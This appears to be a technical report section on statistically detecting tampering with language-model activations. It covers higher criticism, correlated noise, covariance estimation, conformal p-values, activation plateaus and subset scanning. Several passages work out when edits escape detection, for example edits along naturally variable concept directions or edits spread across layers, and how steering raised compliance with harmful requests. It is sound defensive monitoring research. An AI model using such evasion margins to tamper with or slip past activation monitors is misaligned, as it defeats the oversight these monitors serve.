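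A monitor may not know what distribution clean measurements follow. In *Sparse Anomaly Detection Across Referentials*, Stoepker, Castro and Arias-Castro (2023) developed a version of higher criticism that doesn't need that distribution because it replaces the measurements with their ranks. They found that its boundary has the same unequal-variance form, and that using ranks reduces power only a little for many common distributions.

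### What knowing the structure buys

The boundary applies when the affected measurements could be anywhere. With some information about where they are, a monitor can detect much weaker signals.

Suppose all 111 affected values are in one layer, and all shift up by 1.5. A sum over all 131,072 values detects this 12% of the time at a 5% false positive rate. A sum over only the affected layer's 4,096 values detects it about 85% of the time, because the signal is dense within that layer (111 is more than √4,096 = 64). If the affected layer is unknown, the monitor can test all 32 layers with a stricter threshold for each and still detect the shift about 40% of the time.

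Knowing the direction of an edit can help even more. The edit from the start of the report has length 6.4 and moves each of 4,096 coordinates by 0.1. If the monitor doesn't know the direction and adds up the squared coordinates, the edit raises the total by less than half a standard deviation. If the monitor knows the direction, it can project the activations onto that direction to get a single measurement, which the edit shifts by 6.4 standard deviations.

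The monitor might have a list of 10,000 candidate directions instead of the exact one. If it projects onto each candidate and applies the Bonferroni rule, it needs a reading above 4.42, which a shift of 6.4 produces about 98% of the time. This works only if the list contains a direction close to the true one. If the nearest candidate has a cosine similarity of 0.5 with the true direction, the shift is only 3.2 and the detection rate falls to about 11%, or slightly higher if false alarms are counted.

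Singh and colleagues studied a more general version of this idea, in which signals tend to affect whole groups of related measurements, and the groups nest inside larger groups. They replaced the original measurements with differences between the averages of neighbouring groups, which concentrates a scattered signal into a few large numbers. If 111 shifted measurements become three large numbers, the smallest detectable shift falls from about 1.5 to about 0.8. Singh and colleagues also showed that a monitor can learn the groups from a fairly small number of observations, so nobody has to specify them in advance.

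Tampering may also have structure across tokens. An edit that adds the same vector at every token shifts the same coordinates each time, so the affected entries form a block in a table of activations with a row for each token and a column for each coordinate. If we know which tokens are affected, we can average each coordinate over them. Averaging over 100 independent tokens makes a shift of 0.15 as easy to detect as a shift of 1.5 at a single token.

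When neither the rows nor the columns are known, the test has to search for the block. *Sharp minimax risks and phase transitions in sparse submatrix detection* (2026) finds a boundary here too, below which the total error of the best test tends to 1 for the hardest placement of the block. The search can also require too much computation. Singh and colleagues point out that many tests for structured signals have to examine every possible pattern, which is practical only for small problems.

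### Detecting a signal is easier than locating it

When higher criticism raises an alarm, the operator learns that something is probably wrong with a request, but not which activations are responsible. Finding those activations requires a much stronger signal.

Jin and Ke give two further boundaries. If r is below β, even the best method for picking out the affected measurements makes about as many mistakes as declaring every measurement clean. If r is above β, a method can identify most of the affected measurements. Identifying all of them with no false positives requires r above (1 + √(1 − β))².

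For the two running examples, the boundary shifts are:

| Task | 111 affected | 3 affected |
|---|---|---|
| Detect that there is a signal | 1.5 | 3.3 |
| Identify most affected measurements | 3.8 | 4.6 |
| Identify all of them | 7.9 | 6.4 |

Identifying some affected measurements is a more modest goal than identifying most. *Conformalized Multiple Testing under Unknown Null Distribution with Symmetric Errors* (2025) describes a separate "discovery" boundary for this goal, which is still above the detection boundary.

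Locating a signal is harder still when clean measurements have heavier tails than a normal distribution. *Fundamental Limits of Exact Support Recovery in High Dimensions* (Gao and Stoev, 2018) generalised the last boundary to other distributions. For the heavier-tailed Laplace distribution, identifying all 111 affected measurements requires a shift of nearly 12 standard deviations instead of 7.9.

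## What do correlation and limited clean data do to these tests?

The detection rates and boundaries given so far assume that clean measurements are independent and that their distribution is known. Neither assumption holds for real activations.

### A small correlation can ruin a sum

In the earlier example, tampering raises 100 of 10,000 measurements by 2, which moves their sum by two standard deviations if the measurements are independent. If every pair of measurements instead has a correlation of 0.01, the variance of the sum rises from 10,000 to about 1,010,000, because each of the nearly 100 million ordered pairs adds 0.01. The standard deviation rises from 100 to about 1,005, so the same tampering moves the sum by only 0.2 standard deviations.

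A monitor that kept its old threshold would now raise false alarms on more than 40% of clean requests instead of 5%. Raising the threshold to get back to 5% would reduce its detection rate from 64% to 7%. Adding measurements would barely help, because these 10,000 are equivalent to about 99 independent ones for detecting a common shift, and a million would be equivalent to about 100.

The damage depends on the test. Kotekal and Gao (2021), in *Minimax rates for sparse signal detection under correlation*, write each measurement as a possible signal, plus a noise term that all the measurements share, plus noise of its own. With a correlation of 0.01, the shared term has a standard deviation of 0.1. It is the same in every measurement, so a monitor can estimate it from their average and subtract it. Here is how far tampering raises three statistics, in standard deviations of their clean values:

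| Statistic | Independent | Correlation of 0.01 | After subtracting the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 2.0 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Sum of squares | 2.8 | 2.0 | 2.8 |
| Count above 3 | 4.3 | 2.7 | 4.0 |

Subtracting the average restores the tests' ability to detect sparse signals, but not dense ones. If tampering raises all 10,000 measurements by 0.03, subtraction removes the edit along with the shared noise. If the monitor doesn't subtract the average, the sum detects the edit only 9% of the time, compared with 91% without shared noise.

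Kotekal and Gao worked out the best achievable performance for every level of correlation, up to constant factors. Correlations below about 1/√N, which is 0.01 here, make no difference. Moderate correlations reduce performance only when the signal affects nearly all the measurements. Strong correlations make sparse signals easier to detect. At a correlation of 0.9, each measurement's own noise has a standard deviation of only 0.32, so a shift of 1 is more than three standard deviations once the shared noise is removed. These results assume that the direction of the shifts is unknown, which is why a correlation of 0.01 can be harmless in theory and still ruin the plain sum.

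Real activations have more than one shared noise term, and the number of important ones varies between models. According to *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025), one or two directions account for 50% to 90% of the variance in the middle layers of some models. In others, such as Llama-3-8B, it takes hundreds.

### Higher criticism when neighbours move together

Correlation can also be local, so that each measurement is correlated with its neighbours but not with distant ones. *Properties of Higher Criticism Under Strong Dependence* (Hall and Jin, 2008) studies sequences of n measurements in which the correlation falls to zero at a distance of about n^κ, where κ sets the range.

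Short-range correlation barely affects higher criticism. When correlation is long-range, the data behave roughly as if they came in blocks of n^κ identical values, where n is the number of measurements. With 131,072 measurements and κ = 0.4, each block would contain about 111 values, leaving fewer than 1,200 independent ones. Whole blocks cross a cutoff together, so clean scores vary about ten times as much, and the critical value has to rise accordingly.

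Higher criticism can still work after that adjustment. Hall and Jin simulated sequences of 65,536 values with four ranges of dependence, changing the signals to keep the problem equally hard in theory. In one set of simulations, the test missed 4% of signals at the shortest range and 41% at the longest. With about a million values, it missed at most 2%.

Two simpler tests can do better. One uses the largest value, which is less sensitive to long-range correlation because repeating a chance high value across many signals doesn't raise the maximum. The other uses differences between neighbouring values and can be even more powerful, because when clean neighbours are nearly equal, a tiny edit to one of them produces a visible jump. But setting the threshold for a jump requires knowing how closely clean neighbours agree.

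### Using correlation to strengthen a signal

Hall and Jin (2010), in *Innovated higher criticism for detecting sparse signals in correlated noise*, extended this idea to more general correlations. Their method has three steps:

1. Multiply the measurements by a matrix, calculated from their covariance, that makes the clean noise independent with standard deviation 1. In effect, this predicts each measurement from earlier ones and keeps the prediction error, rescaled. The errors vary less than the original measurements, so rescaling them enlarges any signal.
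2. The first step spreads each affected measurement over a small cluster of neighbours. Combine each cluster into a single, larger value.
3. Apply higher criticism to the results. The second step brings back some correlation, so the critical value should come from simulation.

The gain depends on how well the other measurements predict each one. If they explain 75% of its variance, the shift at the detection boundary halves. For 111 affected values out of 131,072, that shift would fall from about 1.5 to 0.75.

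In one simulation, Hall and Jin used 1,000 measurements, each correlated at 0.4 with its immediate neighbours. At the best threshold for each method, the false positive and miss rates added up to 14% for ordinary higher criticism, 3.5% when they added only the first step, and 0.5% for the full method.

The theory assumes that the affected measurements are scattered at random. If an edit moves correlated measurements together, as ordinary text does, the prediction absorbs much of the signal. The theory also assumes that correlations fade with distance. That might hold across tokens or layers, which have a natural order, but the coordinates of a residual stream vector have no such order, so there is no reason to expect neighboring coordinates to be more correlated than distant ones.

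The method also needs an accurate estimate of the covariance. For time-series noise, Hall and Jin calculated that estimation errors become negligible when the clean record is longer than about n^(2−β) observations, where n is the number of measurements and β is the sparsity of the signal. With 131,072 measurements and β = 0.6, that is about 15 million observations.

Ordinary higher criticism is therefore adequate when correlations are short-range. It is also the safer choice when correlations are strong but poorly known, provided its critical value comes from clean data. Innovated higher criticism is better when the covariance is well known and the affected measurements are scattered.

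### Estimating the covariance

The Mahalanobis distance also uses the covariance. It measures how far a set of activations is from the clean average, adjusting for how much each measurement normally varies and how the measurements are correlated. Suppose two measurements have a correlation of 0.9. If both are one standard deviation above average, the distance is only 1.03, because they normally move together. If one is one standard deviation above average and the other is one below, the distance is 4.5.

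The formula is the square root of (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ), where x is the vector of measurements, μ is its clean average and Σ is the covariance matrix. The inverse, Σ⁻¹, is difficult to obtain because the covariance matrix of 4,096 coordinates contains about 8.4 million distinct numbers. If a monitor estimates the matrix from 200 clean examples, the estimate has no variation in at least 3,897 directions. It then has no inverse, because inverting it would mean dividing by zero.

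Covariance estimates are unreliable even when examples far outnumber measurements. Suppose a monitor reduces each of 32 layers to one score, and that clean scores are independent with variance 1. If the covariance matrix is estimated from 200 examples, the estimated variance would range from about 0.36 to 1.96 depending on the direction. The monitor would treat this sampling error as real structure, so if the scores are normal, a threshold designed for a 5% false positive rate would give about 22%.

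The usual remedy is shrinkage, which blends the estimate with a simpler matrix. The best-known version, which Olivier Ledoit and Michael Wolf published in 2004, uses

(1 − λ) × sample covariance + λ × ν × identity matrix.

The last term describes uncorrelated measurements that all have the same variance, ν, which is usually the average variance of the measurements. The blending weight λ is between 0 and 1. A formula calculates it from the data, giving the simple matrix more weight when the sample covariance is noisier. *Raw-Curve Quantum Fingerprints* (2026) combines this estimator with the Mahalanobis distance to authenticate quantum devices, and Min and colleagues use the same combination to pool scores from 28 to 48 layers.

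Ledoit–Wolf shrinkage assumes that the clean examples are independent and come from the same distribution as future requests, though it doesn't require normal data. It chooses λ to make the covariance estimate as accurate as possible overall, not to make tampering easy to detect. Suppose the average variance is 1, but the variance in one direction is only 0.01. A shift of 0.5 in that direction is five standard deviations. With λ = 0.1, the blended variance is 0.109, and the same shift is only 1.5 standard deviations. This prevents a false alarm if the low variance was an accident of the sample, but hides an edit if the low variance was real.

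### The smallest possible p-value

Another approach avoids covariances and simply ranks each new measurement against clean ones. Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, analyse the standard formula:

p = (1 + number of clean examples at least as extreme) / (1 + number of clean examples).

An empirical p-value requires no assumption about the shape of the distribution, but it can't be smaller than 1/(n + 1), where n is now the number of clean examples. With 200 examples, the minimum is 1/201, or about 0.005. A Bonferroni test on 131,072 activations at a 5% false positive rate needs a p-value below 0.05/131,072, which is about 4 in 10 million. No measurement could reach that threshold with 200 examples, however extreme it was, and the monitor would need at least 2.6 million.

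Higher criticism also becomes less sensitive, because it can't use cutoffs beyond about 2.6 standard deviations. When tampering shifts ten of 10,000 measurements by 4 standard deviations, the largest expected excess falls from about 6 standard deviations to 1.3. The loss is much smaller when 100 measurements shift by 2 standard deviations, since most of that evidence appears at lower cutoffs.

Using every token as a separate example helps less than it seems to. Two hundred prompts of a thousand tokens provide 200,000 values for each coordinate, but these values come from only 200 texts and cover only the topics in those texts.

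A monitor can instead combine its measurements into one score per request and rank that score against the scores of clean requests. Two hundred clean requests are then enough for a false positive rate of 1%. But errors can build up again if the monitor pools evidence over many new requests, because it compares them all with the same clean ones. If those clean requests happen to have low scores, every new request looks suspicious.

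By Bates and colleagues' formula for Fisher's method, an intended false positive rate of 5% becomes 20.5% when the monitor pools three times as many requests as it has clean examples. This is an average over possible sets of clean examples. A set that is unlucky by one standard deviation gives a rate of about 53%, and an equally lucky one gives 0.04%.

*Collective Outlier Detection and Enumeration with Conformalized Closed Testing* (2023) gives a correction that multiplies the gap between the critical value and the expected total by √(1 + m/n), where m is the number of requests. For m = 600 and n = 200, the gap doubles. This restores the average rate, but an individual monitor may still have an unlucky calibration set. Bates and colleagues also developed p-values that are valid for a chosen share of calibration sets, such as 90%, but tests using them have somewhat less power.

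### Very large activations

One way around the minimum p-value is to fit a normal distribution to the clean examples and calculate tail probabilities from its formula. This can fail badly because a few activations are enormous.

Chen, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Maximum Activations in Open Large Language Models*, ran 5,000 texts through 27 versions of recent open models. The largest activation in Gemma-3-27B was 696,320, while the median size of the activations for the same token was 31. A 1% change in the largest activation is more than 200 times that median.

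An activation is commonly called "massive" if it is above 100 and more than 1,000 times the median for its token. Chen and colleagues found massive activations in 20 of the 24 models in their main comparison. The largest values in Qwen3.5 models were in the hundreds. Model size did not predict the peak well. Qwen3-32B reached 35,328, but Qwen3-30B-A3B, a model of similar size that uses only some of its weights for each token, reached 1,512. Peaks can also change during training. In one series of models they rose from 7,648 to 10,240 as training continued, so a monitor may need recalibrating after a model update.

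*Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness* (Fahradyan, Ali and colleagues, 2026) summarises earlier findings that a hidden state usually has fewer than ten massive activations, at fixed coordinates and with values that hardly depend on the input. They often occur at the first token, a full stop or a line break.

Suppose a coordinate has mean 0 and standard deviation 1 at 999 tokens of a prompt, but equals 1,000 at the first token. Its standard deviation over all the tokens is about 32. A change of 10 at an ordinary token, which should be easy to detect, is then only about a third of a standard deviation. The first token is more than 31 standard deviations from the mean, and its p-value under a normal distribution has over 200 zeros after the decimal point, so higher criticism or a largest-value test would raise an alarm on every clean prompt.

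Shrinkage lets one high-variance coordinate inflate the variance estimates for the others. If 4,095 coordinates have a standard deviation of 1 and one has a standard deviation of 1,000, the average variance is about 245. With λ = 0.1, the estimated standard deviation of every ordinary coordinate would be about 5 instead of 1.

Because massive activations are predictable, a monitor can calibrate them separately, by coordinate and type of token, and put all the signals on a common scale before combining them. It can also use ranks, although these again limit how small a p-value can be. The problem may be smaller in future models. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026) cites a 2025 project that trained a 1.4-billion-parameter model without the usual outliers by using a different optimiser (the algorithm that adjusts the weights).

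### When ordinary text looks like tampering

A model's activations represent what it is reading, so they change with topic, language and format. The edit of length 6.4 described earlier is small by comparison. If the monitor's clean examples are all English conversation, a switch to Portuguese or computer code could easily move the average as far as the edit does. A test that measures only the distance from the clean average can't distinguish such a switch from tampering.

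Min and colleagues found that their monitor's calibration on general instructions didn't carry over to questions about emails or code, so they had to calibrate the monitor on examples of each.

Length can matter as much as content. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, tested probes, which are small classifiers that read a model's activations, for detecting requests for help with cyberattacks. These probes look for misuse and not tampering, but they face the same problem when clean data change. The researchers trained the following three on short prompts, then tested them on prompts that averaged more than 900,000 tokens:

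| How the probe combines tokens | False positives, short prompts | False positives, long prompts | Attacks missed, long prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averages all tokens | 1.05% | 0.5% | 99.13% |
| Takes the highest-scoring tokens | 1.12% | 82.14% | 0% |
| Takes the highest average over ten tokens | 0.7% | 1.23% | 3.03% |

A longer prompt has more chances to produce a high score. If clean token scores were independent and normal, a threshold of 4.5 would raise a false alarm on 0.3% of prompts with 1,000 tokens and on 95% of prompts with 900,000. Averaging the scores can instead miss a short attack, because hundreds of thousands of ordinary tokens dilute it. The third probe did much better at both avoiding false alarms and catching short attacks, though it also differed from the others in how it weighted tokens.

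A monitor could calibrate separately for each topic, language and length, but this leaves fewer clean examples for each group. If 200 examples are divided equally among ten groups, each group has 20, and the smallest possible p-value rises to 1/21, or nearly 0.05.

It could also adjust each request by its own statistics. Donoho and Jin did something similar with gene data when, at Bradley Efron's suggestion, they rescaled the measurements by their own mean and standard deviation before applying higher criticism. For activations, this would remove any shift or change in spread that a topic causes in all the measurements alike, but like subtracting the average, it would also remove a dense edit. Comparing a request with an untampered run of the same text avoids this problem because the topic and length are identical.

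### Most alarms are false when tampering is rare

On a million requests a day, a monitor with a 1% false positive rate raises about 10,000 false alarms. If 1 request in 100,000 has been tampered with, there are only ten real cases a day, so even a monitor that detects all of them raises about 1,000 false alarms for each true one.

Because real attacks are rare, Kramár and colleagues gave false alarms on ordinary traffic ten times the weight of missed attacks when they set thresholds for their probes.

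A stricter threshold reduces false alarms, but it misses more tampering and requires more clean data. The table uses the earlier example of 100 independent measurements whose average shifts by five standard deviations. The last column is the minimum number of clean examples for a rank-based p-value to get that low:

| False positive rate | Power | False alarms per true alarm | Clean examples needed |
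|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99.6% | 1,004 | 99 |
| 0.1% | 97% | 103 | 999 |
| 0.01% | 90% | 11 | 9,999 |
| 0.001% | 77% | 1.3 | 99,999 |

In the last row, false alarms slightly outnumber true ones even when the signal is five standard deviations, which would be overwhelming in most experiments.

A second test can check the requests that the first one flags. If each had a false positive rate of 1% and their errors were independent, only 1 clean request in 10,000 would fail both. But two tests that use the same activations are likely to wrongly flag the same unusual requests. The second test is more useful if it relies on different evidence, such as the result of recomputing the flagged request on a trusted machine.

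## How small can a change be and still alter what the model does?

An edit to a model's activations does no harm if the output stays the same. A monitor therefore only has to catch edits that change the output, which is much easier if those edits are always large.

### Activation plateaus

Pushing the residual stream a short way in a random direction usually barely changes the model's output, but if you keep pushing, the output eventually starts to change quickly. Researchers call the initial range, where the output barely changes, an activation plateau, and a set of activations that all give nearly the same output a stable region.

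The early evidence comes from models that are now old. In *Activation plateaus and sensitive directions* (2024), Stefan Heimersheim and Jake Mendel rotated activations from GPT-2 small in random directions without changing their length. The output probabilities barely changed until the rotation reached about 40°, which moves the vector by about two-thirds of its length. Artificial activations with the same mean and covariance as real ones had no such plateau, so this resistance to small changes seems to exist only around activations that real text produces.

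In *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024) changed one prompt's activation into another's in 50 small steps. For unrelated prompts, the output stayed close to the first prompt's output, then jumped and stayed close to the second's. The jump was sharper in larger models and in models with more training, and untrained models showed almost no jump. Several other model families behaved similarly, but Gemma did not.

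Shinkle and Heimersheim (2025, *Activation plateaus*) found that in GPT-2 Large, each further layer made the plateau flatter and its edge sharper. Freezing the output of the MLP blocks, which process each token separately, made the plateaus disappear, but freezing attention made little difference.

An edit near the end of the model is therefore less likely to be corrected by later layers. *Not All Errors Are Equal* (2026), a study of computing faults, fits this pattern. It found that early and middle layers could correct injected errors, but errors in the final layers had too few layers after them to be corrected.

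Small edits can change the output despite a plateau, because some prompts are close to a boundary. Suppose a model always picks the most likely token, and the top two have probabilities of 50.1% and 49.9%. Changing the difference between their logits (the scores that the model converts to probabilities) by just over 0.004 is enough to switch the choice. The smallest effective change therefore depends on the prompt, direction and layer.

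### Some directions have less protection

A model's response to changes in random directions is poor evidence of how it will respond to deliberate edits, which usually push activations towards a concept. Heimersheim and Mendel found that GPT-2 was more sensitive to changes towards another real activation than to changes in random directions, but Heimersheim later lost some confidence in that result because the choice of baseline might explain much of it.

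Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, ran a more careful test in June 2026. They rotated the residual stream vector h at layer 2 by an angle θ:

h becomes cos θ × h + sin θ × |h| × d.

Here |h| is the length of h, and d is a vector of length one at right angles to h. The rotation keeps the length of h fixed, so any effect comes from the change in direction. They then measured how far the stream had moved at the second-to-last layer, taking the median over 30 short web texts. The plateau-breaking angle is the smallest θ at which this movement passes a threshold. For each pair of directions, they set the threshold at half the maximum movement that the less responsive direction could produce.

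They measured this angle for each direction in the pair and for mixtures of the two. Let x and y be the parts of the rotation along the two directions at the point where the plateau breaks, each divided by the amount that breaks it alone. The results fit the curve

xᵖ + yᵖ = 1.

If p is 2, an even mixture breaks the plateau at the same total size as either direction alone. If p is above 2, the mixture has to be larger, so the model is especially sensitive to the pure directions. These are the average exponents in Gemma-2-9B:

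| Type of direction | Mean p |
|---|---|
| Difference between matched prompts, such as male and female versions | 2.42 |
| Features found by a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits activations into concepts | 2.28 |
| Directions optimised for their effect on later layers | 2.21 |
| Differences between randomly paired activations | 2.05 |
| Main directions of ordinary variation | 2.03 |
| Random | 2.03 |

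The result for matched prompts held in five other models with 1.7 to 9 billion parameters. When Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim gradually turned those directions towards random ones, p fell from about 2.4 to 2. In a small artificial network whose true features they knew, p was between 3 and 3.4. The language-model figures may therefore be too low, because the directions only approximate the model's real features.

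The effect is smaller than the exponents might suggest. With p = 2.42, an even mixture of two directions needs to be only about 6% larger than a pure one. For a mixture of 100 directions, the same formula gives about 49%, but nobody has tested the formula that far. The exponent doesn't prove that models correct errors, since stable regions could have some other cause that happens to favour these directions.

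Steering experiments show a similar threshold in behaviour. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026), low injection strengths barely affected the model's answers, and high ones made them repetitive or nonsensical. The strength needed for a clear effect differed so much between features that the researchers had to calibrate it separately for each one.

### How large must a change be for a monitor to detect it?

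Suppose clean activations follow a normal distribution with a known mean μ and covariance matrix Σ. How easily a monitor can detect a change δ at one token then depends on the change's Mahalanobis distance, λ, where

λ² = δᵀΣ⁻¹δ.

If all coordinates are independent with standard deviation 1, λ is the length of δ, so a change of length 6.4 has a λ of 6.4. If the change instead points in a direction where clean activations have a standard deviation of 5, its λ is only 1.3.

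**When the monitor knows the direction.** Fonseca Rivera and Africa (2025), in *Steering Awareness*, show that the best test calculates

δᵀΣ⁻¹(h − μ),

which measures how far the activation has moved in the direction of the edit and gives less weight to directions that are normally noisy. Dividing by λ gives a score with standard deviation 1, whose mean is 0 for clean activations and λ for tampered ones. For a 1% false positive rate, the alarm threshold is 2.33. For 90% power, the tampered mean has to be 1.28 above the threshold, because 90% of a normal distribution lies above the point 1.28 standard deviations below its mean. The monitor therefore needs

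λ = 2.33 + 1.28 = 3.61.

It doesn't need to know the strength of the edit, because multiplying δ by a positive number leaves the score unchanged.

**When the monitor doesn't know the direction.** It can use the squared Mahalanobis distance from the mean, which treats every direction alike. With 4,096 coordinates, the clean value averages 4,096 with a standard deviation of √(2 × 4,096) = 90.5, and a threshold of about 4,310 gives a 1% false positive rate. Tampering raises the average by λ² and the standard deviation to √(8,192 + 4λ²). For 90% power, we need

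4,096 + λ² − 1.28 × √(8,192 + 4λ²) = 4,310.

The solution is λ² ≈ 339, or λ ≈ 18.4, about five times the λ needed when the direction is known.

The gap comes from noise in directions that the edit doesn't touch. A monitor that knows the direction can ignore the other 4,095, but the squared distance adds up the noise from all of them. With many dimensions, the λ required grows roughly as the fourth root of their number. Partial knowledge therefore helps, such as knowing that the edit lies within a certain set of directions:

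| Directions the edit could lie in | λ needed |
|---|---|
| 1, known exactly | 3.6 |
| 10 | 5.2 |
| 100 | 7.9 |
| 1,000 | 13 |
| 4,096 | 18 |

These figures are all calculated, and they are optimistic because they assume exact values of μ and Σ, which no monitor has. Fonseca Rivera and Africa also let μ depend on the prompt, so Σ covers only the variation around the average for that prompt. If a monitor uses only the average over all text, differences between topics count as noise, which makes Σ larger and λ smaller.

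### Are effective changes large enough to detect?

Plateau sizes can be roughly converted to the same scale. GPT-2 small's activations have 768 coordinates. If these were independent with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, a typical activation would have length √768 = 27.7, and rotating it by 40° would give a λ of about 19. A monitor that didn't know the direction of the change would need a λ of only about 12 to detect it, so it would easily catch a random change big enough to leave the plateau.

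Edits towards a concept are harder to detect. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim give samples from Gemma-2-9B in which a 20° rotation made the model write about a woman and a 30° rotation made it write about poverty. With Gemma's 3,584 coordinates and the same assumptions, the 20° rotation has a λ of about 21 at a single token, only slightly more than the 18 required when the monitor doesn't know the direction. But ordinary text also varies in gender. If the standard deviation in that direction were five times the average, λ would fall to about 4. A monitor that knew the direction would then catch 97% of such edits, while one that didn't would catch fewer than 2%.

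Real activations could raise or lower these numbers. For example, a few massive activations can make the vector much longer without making most coordinates more variable. Rotating the vector by the same angle would then change it more, and the change would be easier to detect.

### Spreading a change over several layers

Someone could spread an edit across layers so that each layer changes less. Whether this makes the edit harder to detect depends on what the monitor measures.

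Suppose the monitor measures what each layer adds to the stream in a known direction, and that these additions vary independently with a standard deviation of 1. If k layers share a total change of size D equally, each addition shifts by D/k. The sum of the k readings then shifts by D, but its noise has a standard deviation of √k. The pooled signal-to-noise ratio is therefore D/√k, which falls as the change is spread over more layers.

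The residual stream does this addition anyway, because it carries earlier changes forward. A monitor could simply read the stream after the last layer, where the full change D is present however many layers shared it. In a model with 32 layers, the noise there would have a standard deviation of √32 = 5.7. For a total change of 14.4:

| Layers sharing the change | Shift at each layer | Pooled signal from those layers | Signal in the final stream |
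|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14.4 | 14.4 | 2.5 |
| 4 | 3.6 | 7.2 | 2.5 |
| 16 | 0.9 | 3.6 | 2.5 |
| 32 | 0.45 | 2.5 | 2.5 |

The last two columns are in standard deviations. Spreading the change removes the advantage of monitoring layers separately, but it can't reduce the signal below what the final stream contains. The values in the third column apply only if we know which layers to pool. If the monitor adds up all 32 instead, its signal is 2.5, the same as the final stream's, and it would catch 59% of these edits at a 1% false positive rate.

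This calculation assumes that layers don't respond to changes, but measurements show that they do. In *Detecting the Disturbance*, Hahami, Sinha and colleagues (2025) added vectors to the residual stream of Llama-3.1-8B and found that the component of the change along the added vector shrank exponentially over later layers.

One possible reason is that each layer tends to reverse part of what the previous layer wrote. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) found this in five of the seven model families they studied in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*. When they doubled a layer's contribution in Llama 3.1 8B, the next layer opposed it more strongly. They also estimated how the next layer responds to small changes in each direction, and found that it resisted changes in about 3,000 of 4,096 directions. Among the directions that the previous layer used most, the next layer cancelled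 many changes almost completely and enlarged others by about half.

This can't be the only cause of plateaus, since GPT-2 has plateaus but not this kind of correction.

Damping weakens the edit as well as its traces. If each layer removed 10% of any change it received, an edit split equally between 16 consecutive layers would end at only 51% of its full size. Plateaus could reduce it further by absorbing each small piece before the next arrives. A tamperer would then need a larger total change for the same effect, and a monitor that read each layer before the damping might detect the edit more easily because it was spread out. These studies did not divide a fixed edit between layers, so this is a prediction.

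The direction of a change can also shift as it passes through later layers. Fonseca Rivera and Africa trained Gemma 2 9B to report steering. They added the steering vectors at layer 28, and by layer 41 the change had a cosine similarity of only 0.44 with the original vector, though a single linear formula predicted its new direction with a similarity of 0.85. A monitor that looks for the original direction in later layers could therefore miss a change that is still present.

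### Has anyone measured both thresholds in the same model?

No study seems to have measured both the smallest change that alters what the model does and the smallest change an outside monitor can detect, for the same edit in the same model. The closest evidence comes from models' own reports.

The Gemma model that Fonseca Rivera and Africa trained reported 0% of injections at a strength of 0.5, 56% at 1 and 94% at 2. Strength is the multiplier applied to the average difference between activations for a concept and for neutral words. The rate rises more steeply than their formula for an ideal detector implies, since fitting the formula to the figures for strengths 1 and 2 would give about 29% at 0.5.

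The tests of behaviour began at a strength of 4. At strengths between 4 and 32, vectors for wrong answers produced the intended wrong answer in 14% of trials with the original Gemma and 40% with the trained one. Strengths below 4 might also have had an effect, so these results don't show which threshold is lower.

They also tested Qwen 2.5 32B with a vector that encouraged it to comply with harmful requests. The original model complied with 1% of requests without steering, 4% at a strength of 8 and 13% at 16. A version trained to report steering detected 95.5% of concept injections at strengths from 1 to 8, which suggests that steering can be detected before it changes behavior much. But that version was also easier to influence. It complied with 23% of harmful requests without steering and 34% at a strength of 4, the lowest they tried.

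*Language models recognize dropout and Gaussian noise applied to their activations* (Fornasiere, Bronzi and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models with random noise. The models began to locate the noise at roughly a quarter to a half of the strength at which they started failing easy comprehension questions.

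## How well do monitors that read activations perform?

Subset scanning applies higher criticism to a neural network's activations. It searches for the group of activations that together depart furthest from normal.

### Searching for the most unusual group

Rateike, Cintas and colleagues (2023), in *Weakly Supervised Detection of Hallucinations in LLM Activations*, adapted the method to language models. It has four steps:

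1. Run clean text through the model and record every node at one layer. A node is a single coordinate of the layer's output.
2. Run the new text and rank each node's value among its clean values, which gives an empirical p-value for each node.
3. Score groups of nodes with higher criticism or Berk–Jones, using only the p-values in each group.
4. Find the group and cutoff with the highest score.

A layer with 4,096 nodes has 2^4,096 possible groups, a number with 1,234 digits, so no computer could score them all. The search is practical because, for any given cutoff, adding a node with a p-value below it raises the group's score, and adding a node with a p-value above it lowers the score. The best group for that cutoff is therefore exactly the nodes below it. *Identifying Audio Adversarial Examples via Anomalous Pattern Detection* (Akinwande, Speakman and colleagues, 2020) explains that the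 search only has to sort the nodes by p-value and score the first one, the first two, and so on, for a total of 4,096 groups.

Choosing the group after seeing the data changes how the scores behave. If k nodes have p-values below a cutoff t, that group's higher criticism score is √(k × (1 − t)/t), and its Berk–Jones score is k × log(1/t). In the earlier example, tampering raises 100 of 10,000 measurements by 2. Without tampering, the higher criticism score is about 100 at any small cutoff. With tampering, about 29 measurements exceed 3, and the score at that cutoff rises to about 147.

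On clean data, the Berk–Jones score is highest at a cutoff of about 0.37, where it effectively counts the p-values below 0.37. Tampering raises that count by only 1.2 standard deviations, compared with 4.3 for the count of values above 3. So in this kind of scan, Berk–Jones mainly detects dense signals, and higher criticism is better suited to sparse ones.

### Early results on images, audio and text

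All published tests of subset scanning use old systems. *Pattern Detection in the Activation Space for Identifying Synthesized Content* (Cintas, Speakman and colleagues, 2021) used it to detect computer-generated images. In a test on handwritten digits that scanned one image at a time, Berk–Jones had an AUROC of 0.956 at the second convolutional layer, and higher criticism had 0.661. This fits the calculation above if a wholly generated image changes many nodes slightly.

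They also scanned groups of images together. The p-values form a table with a row for each image and a column for each node. The search finds the best images for the current nodes, then the best nodes for those images, and repeats until the score stops rising. This can get stuck on a group that isn't the best, so the search restarts several times from random positions.

Detection worked much better when the scan pooled images. One test used photographs of faces that software had edited to change features such as hair colour. At one layer, scanning single photographs gave an AUROC of 0.351, which is worse than guessing. Scanning groups of photographs gave an AUROC of 0.997 for distinguishing groups with 20% edited photographs from groups with none, because the edits affected the same nodes across photographs.

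When generated images made up 10% or less of a group, scanning images one at a time worked better than scanning them as a group. This matters for a defender because tampering might affect only one request in thousands.

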